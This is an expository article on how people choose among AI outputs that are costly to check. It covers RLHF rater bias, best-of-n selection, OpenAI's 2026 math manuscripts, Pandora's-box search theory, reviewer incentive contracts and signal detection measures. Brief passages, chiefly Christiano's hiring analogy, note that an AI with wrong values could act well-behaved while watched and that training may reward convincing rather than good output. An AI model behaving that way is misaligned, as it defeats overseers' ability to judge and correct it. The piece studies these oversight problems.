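# How well human overseers choose among AI outputs whose quality is costly to verify

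## What the overseer chooses between, and why checking is costly

Overseeing AI output often means choosing among several answers to one request, which an AI system can write for very little money. A person decides which of them to accept, use or reward. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to fix a bug in a payment system and gets three patches back, each with tidy code and a confident note on what caused the fault. Reading one patch closely takes twenty minutes. Building a copy of the payment system in which the bug appears takes forty, and each trial run after that takes five. If she has an hour, she can run all three patches but read none closely, or read all three closely but run none. Either way she can miss a problem, because a patch that fixes the reported bug may break refunds, and code that looks right may fail when it runs.

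The programmer is the overseer here, the person who judges AI outputs and decides which to accept, and each patch is a candidate. A check, or verification, is any work that reveals some or all of a candidate's quality. The verification cost is the time, money, skill or effort that work takes. The check takes twenty minutes for someone who knows the programming language, but someone who doesn't would have to learn it first or pay somebody else to do the check.

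An overseer can see tidy code or a confident note without checking the work, but these cues may or may not go with quality. Confidence can be nearly worthless as a cue. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge made of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness in such work as "hard to establish without expert review". In the organisers' own trial, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up when experts reviewed them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

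Nobody can tell from the programmer's choice alone whether she chose well. Researchers who study such choices need a gold label, a verdict on quality that they trust and the overseer does not see, such as the result of a long hidden test suite. With gold labels, they can count choice errors, the cases where she passed over a better candidate. They can also measure the size of each error (its regret) and estimate how much loss a better checking plan would have prevented (the avoidable loss).

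### Three ways to lose a good result

The programmer may end her hour with a bad patch because the model never wrote a good one, so choosing carefully would not have helped. She may have looked at a good patch and preferred another. Or she may have stopped looking too soon, merging the first patch after it passed a quick trial and never opening the second, which was better. Psychologists call this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard. It is often sensible when looking takes time or effort, so missing a better patch this way is not necessarily a mistake.

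More candidates cure only the first problem. If each candidate has a chance *p* of being good, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, then a set of *n* contains at least one good candidate with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take *p* = 0.2. Three candidates contain a good one 49% of the time, ten candidates 89%, thirty more than 99%. But an overseer who cannot tell good from bad and picks at random gets a good one 20% of the time, whatever *n* is. The whole gain from generating more has to come through the choosing, and choosing gets harder as the set grows, since an hour spread over thirty patches is two minutes each. (Candidates from one model tend to share its mistakes, so real sets improve more slowly than the formula implies.)

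### Where people make these choices

The choices with the widest effect are probably those used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two or more outputs for the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that score highly. No step measures quality directly. Raters' random errors do limited harm because they roughly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not cancel. If raters regularly favour the longer answer because checking the content takes too long, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and training pushes the original model to write them.

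Raters need to be quick because developers need so many verdicts. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* cites the remark in the context of reinforcement learning. Within weeks, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Tao had thought too hard for AI to solve in real time. The model apparently didn't need expert feedback at every step of its training. Tao's point about the expense of human grading still holds, since OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists independently grade the proofs from that one exam.

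The everyday form of this choice is best-of-n selection, which means generating *n* candidates for one request and keeping the one that looks best. A mathematics professor writing in Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* compares it to several students who work on an exam separately, then meet and hand in only the strongest solution. In the case he describes, the models grade their own attempts. A person who asks a chatbot for four versions of a paragraph and keeps one does the same thing by hand. They can check a paragraph simply by reading it, but checking a summary of case law means opening the cases, which is the work they hoped to avoid by asking for a summary.

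Overseers also choose among research proposals. A laboratory with a hundred machine-written ideas and money for two must pick before anyone knows the results. The only full check on an idea is to run the study, which can take months and spends the money the laboratory was deciding whether to commit. An expert's reading is a cheaper, partial check, though researchers dispute whether judging research is any easier than doing it.

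An output is easy to check when a machine can do the checking and the consequences show up at once. Checking is slow or difficult when the consequences take months to appear, or when only a handful of people have the skill to judge. How clever the output is matters little, since a test suite can expose most faults in even an ingenious sorting routine in a second. Easy checks also tend to cover less than the overseer needs to know. For example, code can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody wrote a test for.

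### Employees smarter than their employer

The researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the worry in the literature on alignment, which is about getting AI systems to do what people intend. He imagines hiring employees much smarter than himself. If he wants a good layout for the components on a chip, he can collect proposals, test them and pay according to the results. Suppose he instead wants them to design an AI that is smarter than anyone and will act on its own in the world. He can test it in many environments, but an AI with the wrong values would have every reason to look well-behaved while he was watching. Even afterwards, he has no clear way to judge the work.

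The obvious fallback is to pay only for proposals he can understand and that are clearly good. Christiano's objection is that this turns the employees' ingenuity towards proposals that convince him, and most convincing ideas may not be good ones. He could set the bar so high that anything passing it must be sound. That much vigilance, he suspects, could be harder than coming up with the idea himself. This is the case where verification cost exceeds the cost of doing the work, and delegation stops making sense. (His own proposal is to hire a second team to argue against the first.)

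The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has made a version of this worry into a research problem called "systematic human error". *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, describes a model that produces text, code or actions, and human raters whose stated preferences developers use to align it. The model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI systems that advise them. The paper lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of error. Its example is a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

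AISI also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory find out, even if no rater can see it immediately. This is a milder case than Christiano's second one. Measuring how well raters choose requires this assumption, because without a knowable true quality there is no gold label to score them against. The central difficulty is then the time and effort needed to check outputs. One of AISI's open questions is whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that slower raters produce less training data. AISI notes that an ideal chooser would decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and asks whether people judging AI outputs do so.

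### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that they fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000 per result. The average covers published results, so it probably understates the cost per success once the thousands of failures are included.

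Many of OpenAI's papers exceed 100 pages, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the collection contains, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Even sorting the papers is slow. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and one mathematician found just going through the abstracts overwhelming. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, of which seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those seven had a formal verification.

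Mathematicians have to choose which of the manuscripts to read, trust and build on. This is not strictly best-of-n, since the manuscripts answer different questions. The cues mathematicians can check quickly are not much use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor, a colleague of his writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Rejecting a stranger's proof for bad prose is fair when most such proofs are wrong, but here it could lead an expert to throw out a correct one. In OpenAI's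 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

Part of the collection has a much better check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Reports differ on how much of the release Lean covers. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising The Verge, gives 300 main results covered against 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, while Hindustan Times counts 127 of the 372 problems, about a third. The proportions may differ because one is based on manuscripts and the other on problems.

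A Lean proof shows that its steps follow logically, but not that the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Someone also has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians cared about. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the collection four days after its release.

OpenAI's earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows that a formal check can verify something other than the proof it is meant to support. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge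 later showed that this apparently quick check did not cover the paper's proof, because the Lean code does not correspond to it. Readers who trusted the proof because the code had been verified were therefore relying on a check of something else. Hansen thinks the code does capture a valid solution, though not the one in the paper.

Errors in the October release surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, and it revised fourteen more. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. He argues that the model's own verification must be fairly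 good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. The argument has some force, but he made it when hardly anyone could have read more than a sliver of the material, so the error count at that stage is only a minimum. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part without Lean proofs.

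Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have spared readers some of the sorting. On 26 October the company announced a later result, saying its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists rely on, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then no mathematician outside the committee can check it.

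## Theory: when a check is worth its price

A check is worthwhile when its result could change what the overseer does next and that change is worth more than the resources the check uses. Economists often study this trade-off with a model in which someone searches through closed boxes. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) gave each box a prize of unknown value *v* and a known fee *c* for opening it. The searcher, whom he called Pandora, knows the odds of each possible prize in every box. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and when she stops she keeps the best prize she has found. She may not keep a box she hasn't opened.

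The programmer choosing among patches is in roughly this position, with the patches as boxes and the verification cost as the fee. Suppose she has two patches left. Patch A works with probability 0.6 and patch B with probability 0.5, independently of each other. A working patch is worth 100 to her, and a broken one is worth 0, the same as merging nothing. Checking a patch costs 10 and tells her for certain whether it works.

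### The reservation value

Suppose a searcher already has something worth *s* and is wondering whether to open one more box. If the box holds less than *s*, she keeps what she has and has wasted the fee. If it holds more, she gains the difference. The reservation value is the *s* at which the average gain exactly equals the fee:

*c* = E[max(*v* − *s*, 0)]

Here E means the average over the possible values of *v*. A searcher should open the box if the best value they already have is below *s*, and leave it shut if that value is above *s*. For a patch that is worth either 100 or nothing, the gain is 100 − *s* with probability *p*, so *s* = 100 − *c*/*p*. This gives *s* = 83.3 for patch A and *s* = 80 for patch B.

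Weitzman proved that the best plan is to open boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop once the best prize found so far is higher than the reservation value of every box still closed. The programmer therefore checks A first. If it works, she has 100, which is more than B's reservation value of 80, so she merges A without checking B. If A is broken, she checks B. Her average payoff is −10 + 60 + 0.4 × (−10 + 50) = 66, compared with 65 if she started with B. The rule amounts to satisficing with a standard derived from the cost of checking.

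Sometimes the best box to open first is one with a lower average payoff. In Weitzman's example, which Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) simplify by leaving out interest rates in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a company could develop two technologies. Technology A costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal odds. Technology B costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. A costs less, saves more on average and always saves something. But its reservation value is only 70, against 140 for B, so the best plan is to develop B first. Starting with B yields 78 on average, while starting with A yields 75.

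The reason is that a searcher who draws a bad prize can move on to the next box, so how bad the prize is doesn't affect the best order for opening them. A box is worth opening early for its chance of holding a prize good enough to end the search. An overseer with one safe candidate and one odd, ambitious candidate may therefore do well to test the ambitious one first, provided the test takes little time or effort and a failure does no damage.

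One number per box is enough, which is surprising because a full plan has to cover every possible sequence of results. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl found a short proof in 2016, which Beyhaghi and Cai retell. The proof caps each box's value at its reservation value, so the box counts for the smaller of *v* and *s*. By the definition of *s*, the cap lowers the box's average value by exactly the fee. A searcher who always keeps an opened box whose value exceeds *s* therefore earns, on average, the capped value of the box she keeps, as though opening boxes were free. If she opens such a box and doesn't keep it, she earns less. So no plan can do better on average than someone who sees all the capped values for free and takes the largest.

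Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value, so a prize above its own cap is also above every remaining cap, and she stops and takes it. For the two patches, A's capped value is 83.3 with probability 0.6, and B's is 80 with probability 0.5. The expected value of the larger one is 0.6 × 83.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 80, again 66.

Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic. In his model, the searcher learns nothing about one box from opening another. She cannot abandon a check halfway or run several at once, she is indifferent to risk, and she has no deadline. She knows in advance how much time or money each check will take. The programmer with an hour does not meet several of these conditions, and she would need a track record with the model to know that A's chance is 0.6. Weitzman warned that his rule does not extend easily to other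 cases and suggested it as a rough guide for planning.

### Taking a patch unopened

People often accept AI output without checking it, but in Weitzman's model a searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this restriction. Her searcher may stop searching and take a closed box, which is worth its expected value.

This gives the programmer better options. She can merge A at once, which yields 60 on average. Or she can check A, merge it if it works, and otherwise merge B without checking it, which yields −10 + 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 70 on average. That is more than the 66 she gets if she has to check whatever she merges. Once A has failed, a check on B would be wasted, because she has no better option than B even if the check shows that it fails too.

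| Policy | Average result, check costs 10 | Average result, check costs 25 | Merges a broken patch when the other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A unchecked | 60 | 60 | 20% of the time |
| Check A, then B if A fails, and merge only a patch that passed | 66 | 45 | never |
| Check A, and merge B unchecked if A fails | 70 | 55 | never |

Doval gives each box a backup value in addition to its reservation value. The backup value is the value in hand at which the searcher is indifferent between checking the box and taking it unopened. A check helps here by revealing that the box is worse than what the searcher already has, so the backup value *b* solves *c* = E[max(*b* − *v*, 0)]. For a patch, *b* is *c*/(1 − *p*), or 25 for A and 20 for B. If A were the only patch left, the programmer should merge it unchecked when she has less than 25 in hand, check it when she has between 25 and 83.3, and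 ignore it when she has more.

With several boxes, these two numbers no longer determine the order in which to check them. Suppose checking B costs 9 instead of 10. B's reservation value rises to 82, still below A's 83.3, so Weitzman's rule starts with A. That is correct if the programmer must check whatever she merges. If she may merge unchecked, she should check B first and fall back on A without checking it, which yields 71 instead of the 70 she would get by starting with A. Either way she makes only one check, so she may as well make the less costly one.

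No fixed ranking can correct the rule, because the best order for the remaining checks can depend on the results of earlier ones. Doval shows this with a student who has offers from three schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him. School B is worth 0 or 3. School C is usually worth nothing, sometimes worth 1.5, and has a one in twenty chance of being worth 10. He should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If it is worth 1.5, he should visit A next. If it is worth nothing, he should visit B next, because if B is also worth nothing, he can enrol at A without seeing it and save the visit cost.

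Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds it and stays fast as the number of boxes grows. Their proof relies on boxes with three possible values. When every candidate either works or doesn't, as with the patches, a fast exact method exists. For the general case, they give a method that gets as close to the optimum as one likes in a reasonable time. They also show that there is always a best plan in which the searcher might take only one particular box unopened, and does so only if nothing good enough turns up before it.

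Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, show that the better of two simple plans earns at least half as much as the best plan. One simple plan follows Weitzman's rule and never takes a closed box. The other opens nothing and takes the box with the highest average value. The paper splits the best plan's earnings into what it gets from opened boxes, after fees, and what it gets from a closed one. Weitzman's rule earns at least as much as the first part, because no plan earns more from opened boxes. Taking the best closed box earns at least as much as the second part. Together the simple plans earn at least as much as the best plan, so one of them must earn at least half as much.

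Half is the worst case, and for the patches the better simple plan gets 66 out of 70, or 94%. A searcher can improve the guarantee by deciding beforehand which boxes she will never open and which she will take only after opening. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best such commitment secures at least 63% of the optimum, and at least 80% when there are two boxes. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, a 2008 paper on wireless networks had already established the 80% guarantee for any number of boxes, but few people in the field knew of it until recently. All these guarantees assume that the boxes are independent and the searcher knows the odds.

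### Errors a careful chooser should make

The programmer's best plan with one check is worth 80 − *c*, and merging A unchecked is worth 60, so she should stop checking once a check costs more than 20. Below that cost she never merges a broken patch when the other one works, but above it she does so whenever A is broken and B works, which is 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). Her rate of choice errors therefore jumps from zero to 20% when the cost passes 20, although her average result barely changes there.

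Counting errors can therefore mislead in both directions, and an evaluator has to know what checking cost to tell reasonable errors from careless ones. When a check costs 25 points, a programmer who merges A unchecked has an average regret of 20 points against gold labels, none of it avoidable. A colleague who checks everything he merges at that cost makes no choice errors but averages only 45 points, an avoidable loss of 15. If a check costs 10 points, a programmer who merges A unchecked makes the same errors as the first one, but loses 10 points each time that she could have avoided losing.

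The example also assumes that merging a broken patch does no harm. Suppose it does, say by breaking refunds. With checks at 10, once the damage from a bad merge exceeds 20, the programmer should check B if A has failed, because checking B is worth 40 to her and merging it blind is worth less. Weitzman's rule then gives her the best plan after all.

Dependence between candidates can have the opposite effect and make a check less valuable. Checking A helps only when A is broken and B works. Suppose both patches come from one model and tend to share its mistakes, so that B works 70% of the time when A does but only 20% of the time when A is broken. Each patch is still as likely to work as before, but the chance that A is broken and B works falls from 20% to 8%, so a check costing 10 is no longer worth it. She should merge A unchecked, for an expected 60, because checking A first would give her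 an expected 58. Dependence also undermines the simple policies. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when values can depend on each other in any way, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best pre-set order would earn.

Many real checks settle only part of the question. A quick test run might catch some broken patches and miss others. Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025), in *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, let the searcher pay a small fee for a partial look before deciding whether to pay for a full one. She must still open a box fully before taking it. Their example is a company that holds remote interviews before inviting candidates on site. Finding the best plan is NP-hard here too, but in their numerical tests simple thresholds identified the right action in more than 92% of situations on average. The best plan used partial looks more often when there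 were many boxes and they were alike, which is a fair description of a batch of answers from one model.

A partial check can be worthwhile even when a full check isn't. Suppose a full check costs 25, and a quick test costing 3 passes every working patch but catches half the broken ones. Unlike the company, the programmer may merge a patch without a full check. She runs the quick test on A, then merges A if it passes or B unchecked if A fails. This yields 67, compared with 60 for merging A unchecked, and halves her rate of choice errors to 10%.

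### More candidates and a cheap cue

An overseer cannot check each of a hundred candidates, so she is likely to go by a cue that is easy to notice, such as fluency or a confident tone. Suppose she picks the candidate that scores highest on that cue and checks nothing. If quality and cue are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and both are measured in standard deviations, a candidate whose cue is *x* above average has an expected quality *rx* above average.

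Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve. The best quality and the highest cue in the set both average *m*, so the candidate she picks has an average quality of *rm*. Her expected regret is *m* − *rm*, or (1 − *r*)*m*. The table uses *r* = 0.71, roughly the correlation between cue and quality when the cue is half quality and half unrelated noise.

| Candidates | Quality of the best | Quality of the one chosen | Expected regret |
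|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 | 0.94 |

Her regret grows as candidates are added, but so does the quality of the output she chooses. She always secures 71% of the possible gain. Rising regret is therefore a poor reason to generate fewer candidates, but it does make a better cue, or a few real checks among the leading candidates, more valuable.

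The calculation assumes that the cue still predicts quality among the highest-scoring candidates, since those are the only ones she picks. Real cues may well fail there. If developers have trained a model on ratings that reward confident prose, its most confident answers may not be its best, even if confidence and quality were correlated in ordinary writing. The calculation also assumes that candidates do not share mistakes.

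Overseers can use a cue to screen many candidates and then verify a few. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) models a system that screens *K* records with little effort but can verify only *B* of them. If it verified records at random, its hit rate would be the share of records that are informative. Screening raises the hit rate by an amount proportional to the square root of *JK*/*B*, where *J* measures how well the screening score identifies records worth verifying. Screening four times as many records therefore doubles this gain, even if the screen is weak.

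That is a best case, and You shows that it can be attained only in the limit of weak screening. When checks are very scarce, the benefit depends on how often extremely high scores occur. If scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only logarithmically with extra screening, much as the table's gains shrink from one row to the next. You also assumes that verification reveals for certain whether a record was informative, and that nobody is trying to fool the screen.

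Even a small error rate can remove much of the benefit of checking. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a small language model answer 512 school maths problems 32 times each. About 21% of the answers were right. A program compared each answer with the known solution and picked one of the 32. When its verdicts were perfect, it picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the problems, which were all the problems that had a correct answer among the 32. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, it picked a correct answer for only 53.1%. At 30% reversed, the figure was 28.7%, and at 50% the program did no better than picking at random.

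This is best-of-n selection with a machine verifier, so the numbers do not measure how well people choose, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no check. If a hard problem has one correct answer among the 32 and 10% of verdicts are wrong, the checker accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers, and it accepts the right one 90% of the time. Someone who picked at random from the accepted answers would get the right one about 27% of the time. Taking the most common answer, which needs no verifier, scored 45.5% in Hou's test, well above the score with the verifier that was wrong 30% of the time.

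False acceptances matter more as good candidates become rarer. If 1% of candidates are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad, about 85% of what it accepts is bad. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call a version of this the contamination trap. They study automated systems that generate ideas, keep those a verifier accepts and retrain on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, a false positive rate that was once harmless can let in invalid results faster than genuine ones.

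Hou also used the faulty verifier to train the model, and the noise did much less harm there than in selection. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from perfect verdicts, while selection kept 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes largely cancel, whereas selection depends on one chosen candidate. A verifier that checked only the format of an answer kept just 30% and 16% of the training gain. The results come from one small model and two runs per setting, but they fit the earlier point about random errors and shared biases among raters. Human reviewers are likely to make both kinds of mistake.

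### When someone else pays for the mistake

The programmer in these examples does her own checking and gets the benefit. An employee who reviews AI output also puts in the effort, but much of the harm from a missed error falls on the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to check the AI's answer. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The worker weighs their reward for success against their effort, and the employer values the same outcome differently.

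In this model, a small difference in skill between workers can produce a large difference in how much they delegate and in the quality of the work. For any given amount of checking, a worker's payoff is linear in the share of work they delegate, so they delegate everything or nothing unless both give exactly the same payoff.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. A worker too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort will do the task by hand if the effort of doing so is 1.3, but will delegate everything without checking if it is 1.5. In the second case, the worker gains only 0.1 by delegating, but the success rate drops from 75% to 65% and the value to the employer falls from about 7.1 to 4.9.

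Better checking skills can make a worker's output worse. As the worker whose manual effort costs 1.3 gets better at spotting AI errors, delegating with a light check eventually becomes slightly more attractive than working by hand. In the paper's settings, the worker then catches about 18% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to about 70%. Further improvement in checking eventually raises quality again.

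These workers all choose correctly by their own standards, without psychological bias. The loss arises because worker and employer value outcomes differently. If their interests matched exactly, access to AI could not lower the value of the work. The sudden switches occur only if extra checking effort brings diminishing returns, the burden of checking rises at least in proportion to the effort, and payoffs are linear in the amount delegated.

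An employer could try to close the gap by paying reviewers for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that when an AI rarely errs, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already right, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. An employer might reasonably respond by accepting occasional failures, delaying the new system or choosing a less reliable one that keeps reviewers engaged.

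Yin, Su and Li (2026) give a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The employer sees whether the final answer was correct but not how hard the reviewer worked, and pays *R* for each correct answer. A reviewer who makes no effort still collects *R* most of the time. Extra effort can raise the reviewer's pay only when the AI has erred, so the expected gain from it is proportional to *R* × *p*. To hold effort steady as *p* falls, the employer has to raise *R* in proportion to 1/*p*.

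In the simplest case, the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort *e*, and the cost of that effort is *e*²/2. If a correct answer pays *R* and the AI errs with probability *p*, the reviewer will choose *e* = *Rp*. An employer who wants half of the errors caught must then pay 5 per correct answer when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. Spot checks and nonlinear bonuses do not solve this problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, though possibly as slowly as the logarithm of 1/*p*. They assume that reviewers are rational and know how often the AI errs, and that pay cannot go below zero. Without the last condition, an employer could impose large fines for missed errors and would not need to pay so much.

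Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors, showing a wrong AI answer on a small share of tasks and paying a bonus each time the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on the AI's own error rate. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 is enough for reviewers to catch half of them. This costs the employer an average of 0.25 per task, however reliable the AI is. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, so the employer has to imitate the AI's natural mistakes or reuse old ones.

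Reviewers may also be wrong about how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this by having workers choose their effort based on their beliefs about the AI. In this model, whether a better AI improves their joint work depends partly on those beliefs.

Wharton advises employers to prefer AI systems whose weaknesses are predictable, and the contract arithmetic supports this. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of tasks overall, but all its errors fall within a tenth of the tasks, and reviewers can tell which tasks these are. The error rate on those tasks is 10%, so an employer can keep reviewers alert by paying 5 per correct answer on a tenth of the work, instead of 50 per correct answer on all of it.

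## How choice errors are measured

Two overseers can be right equally often but do very different amounts of damage. The table below gives an invented example in which Ruth and Tom handle the same five requests. For each request, a model writes two patches, and each overseer decides which are acceptable, then merges one or neither. Values are in points, with negative values for harmful patches and 0 for merging neither.

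| Request | Value of patch 1 | Value of patch 2 | Ruth accepts | Ruth merges | Tom accepts | Tom merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | −50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −60 | −20 | neither | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −30 | −90 | neither | neither | 2 | 2 |

Choice accuracy is the share of requests on which the overseer chose the best option available. Ruth and Tom both score three out of five. Ruth twice merged a good patch when a slightly better one was available, losing 10 points each time. Tom's two errors broke things and lost 60 and 90 points. Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the one chosen. Averaged over the five requests, it is 4 points for Ruth and 30 for Tom.

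Choice accuracy also depends on the size of the set. Someone who picks at random is right half the time with two candidates and a tenth of the time with ten, so a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates. To calculate regret, an evaluator has to rate the value of every candidate on a single scale, which is feasible for software patches but much harder for research plans.

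Five of the ten patches are good, meaning that merging one of them is better than merging neither. Ruth accepts none of the bad patches but rejects two of the good ones, so her false acceptance rate is 0 and her false rejection rate is 40%. Tom's false acceptance rate is 40% and his false rejection rate is 0. Each judges eight of the ten patches correctly, so an evaluator who looked only at the share of correct verdicts would again see no difference between them.

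### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell good from bad from how readily they say yes. It assumes that the overseer forms an impression of each patch, which can be written as a single number. The impressions of good patches and of bad patches form two overlapping bell curves, with the good ones higher on average. The overseer accepts any patch whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

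*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here the hit rate *H* is the share of good patches accepted, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of bad patches accepted. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

Ruth accepted no bad patches, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of items. Ruth's hit rate becomes 3.5/6 and her false-alarm rate 0.5/6, which gives *d'* = 1.59 and *c* = 0.59. Tom's rates become 5.5/6 and 2.5/6, so his *d'* is also 1.59 but his *c* is −0.59. They are equally good at telling patches apart, and Ruth wants more evidence before she accepts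 one. (With only ten patches the correction has a large influence on these figures. A real study would need many more.)

Tom's main problem is that his threshold is too low for the damage a bad patch can do, so teaching him to spot faults would not fix it. If the penalty for every bad patch were only 1 point, Tom's average regret would be 0.4 and Ruth's would still be 4. The best threshold also depends on the adviser's accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that a lenient threshold improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

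The sign of *c* depends on what the researcher calls a signal. In *Beyond AI advice*, a negative *c* means a tendency to accept. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, a hit is the correct rejection of a flawed recommendation, so a negative *c* means a tendency to reject.

People can perform equally well overall even when they differ in criterion, which is how much evidence they consider sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people evaluate hypotheses. Recommendations change people's criterion, and so which errors they make, while help with hypotheses leaves it about the same as without AI.

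Sensitivity (*d'*) describes how well an overseer judges candidates one at a time, and an overseer with the same sensitivity chooses less accurately from a larger set. Suppose an overseer with a *d'* of 1.59 always picks the candidate that makes the best impression. They pick the good candidate 87% of the time when the set also contains one bad candidate, but about 54% of the time when it contains nine bad ones.

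### Errors that are nobody's fault

The programmer choosing between two patches had an average regret of 20 points when she merged A without checking, whether a check would have deducted 25 points or 10. Checking would have reduced her overall loss only in the 10-point case, so her regret alone doesn't show whether she was careless.

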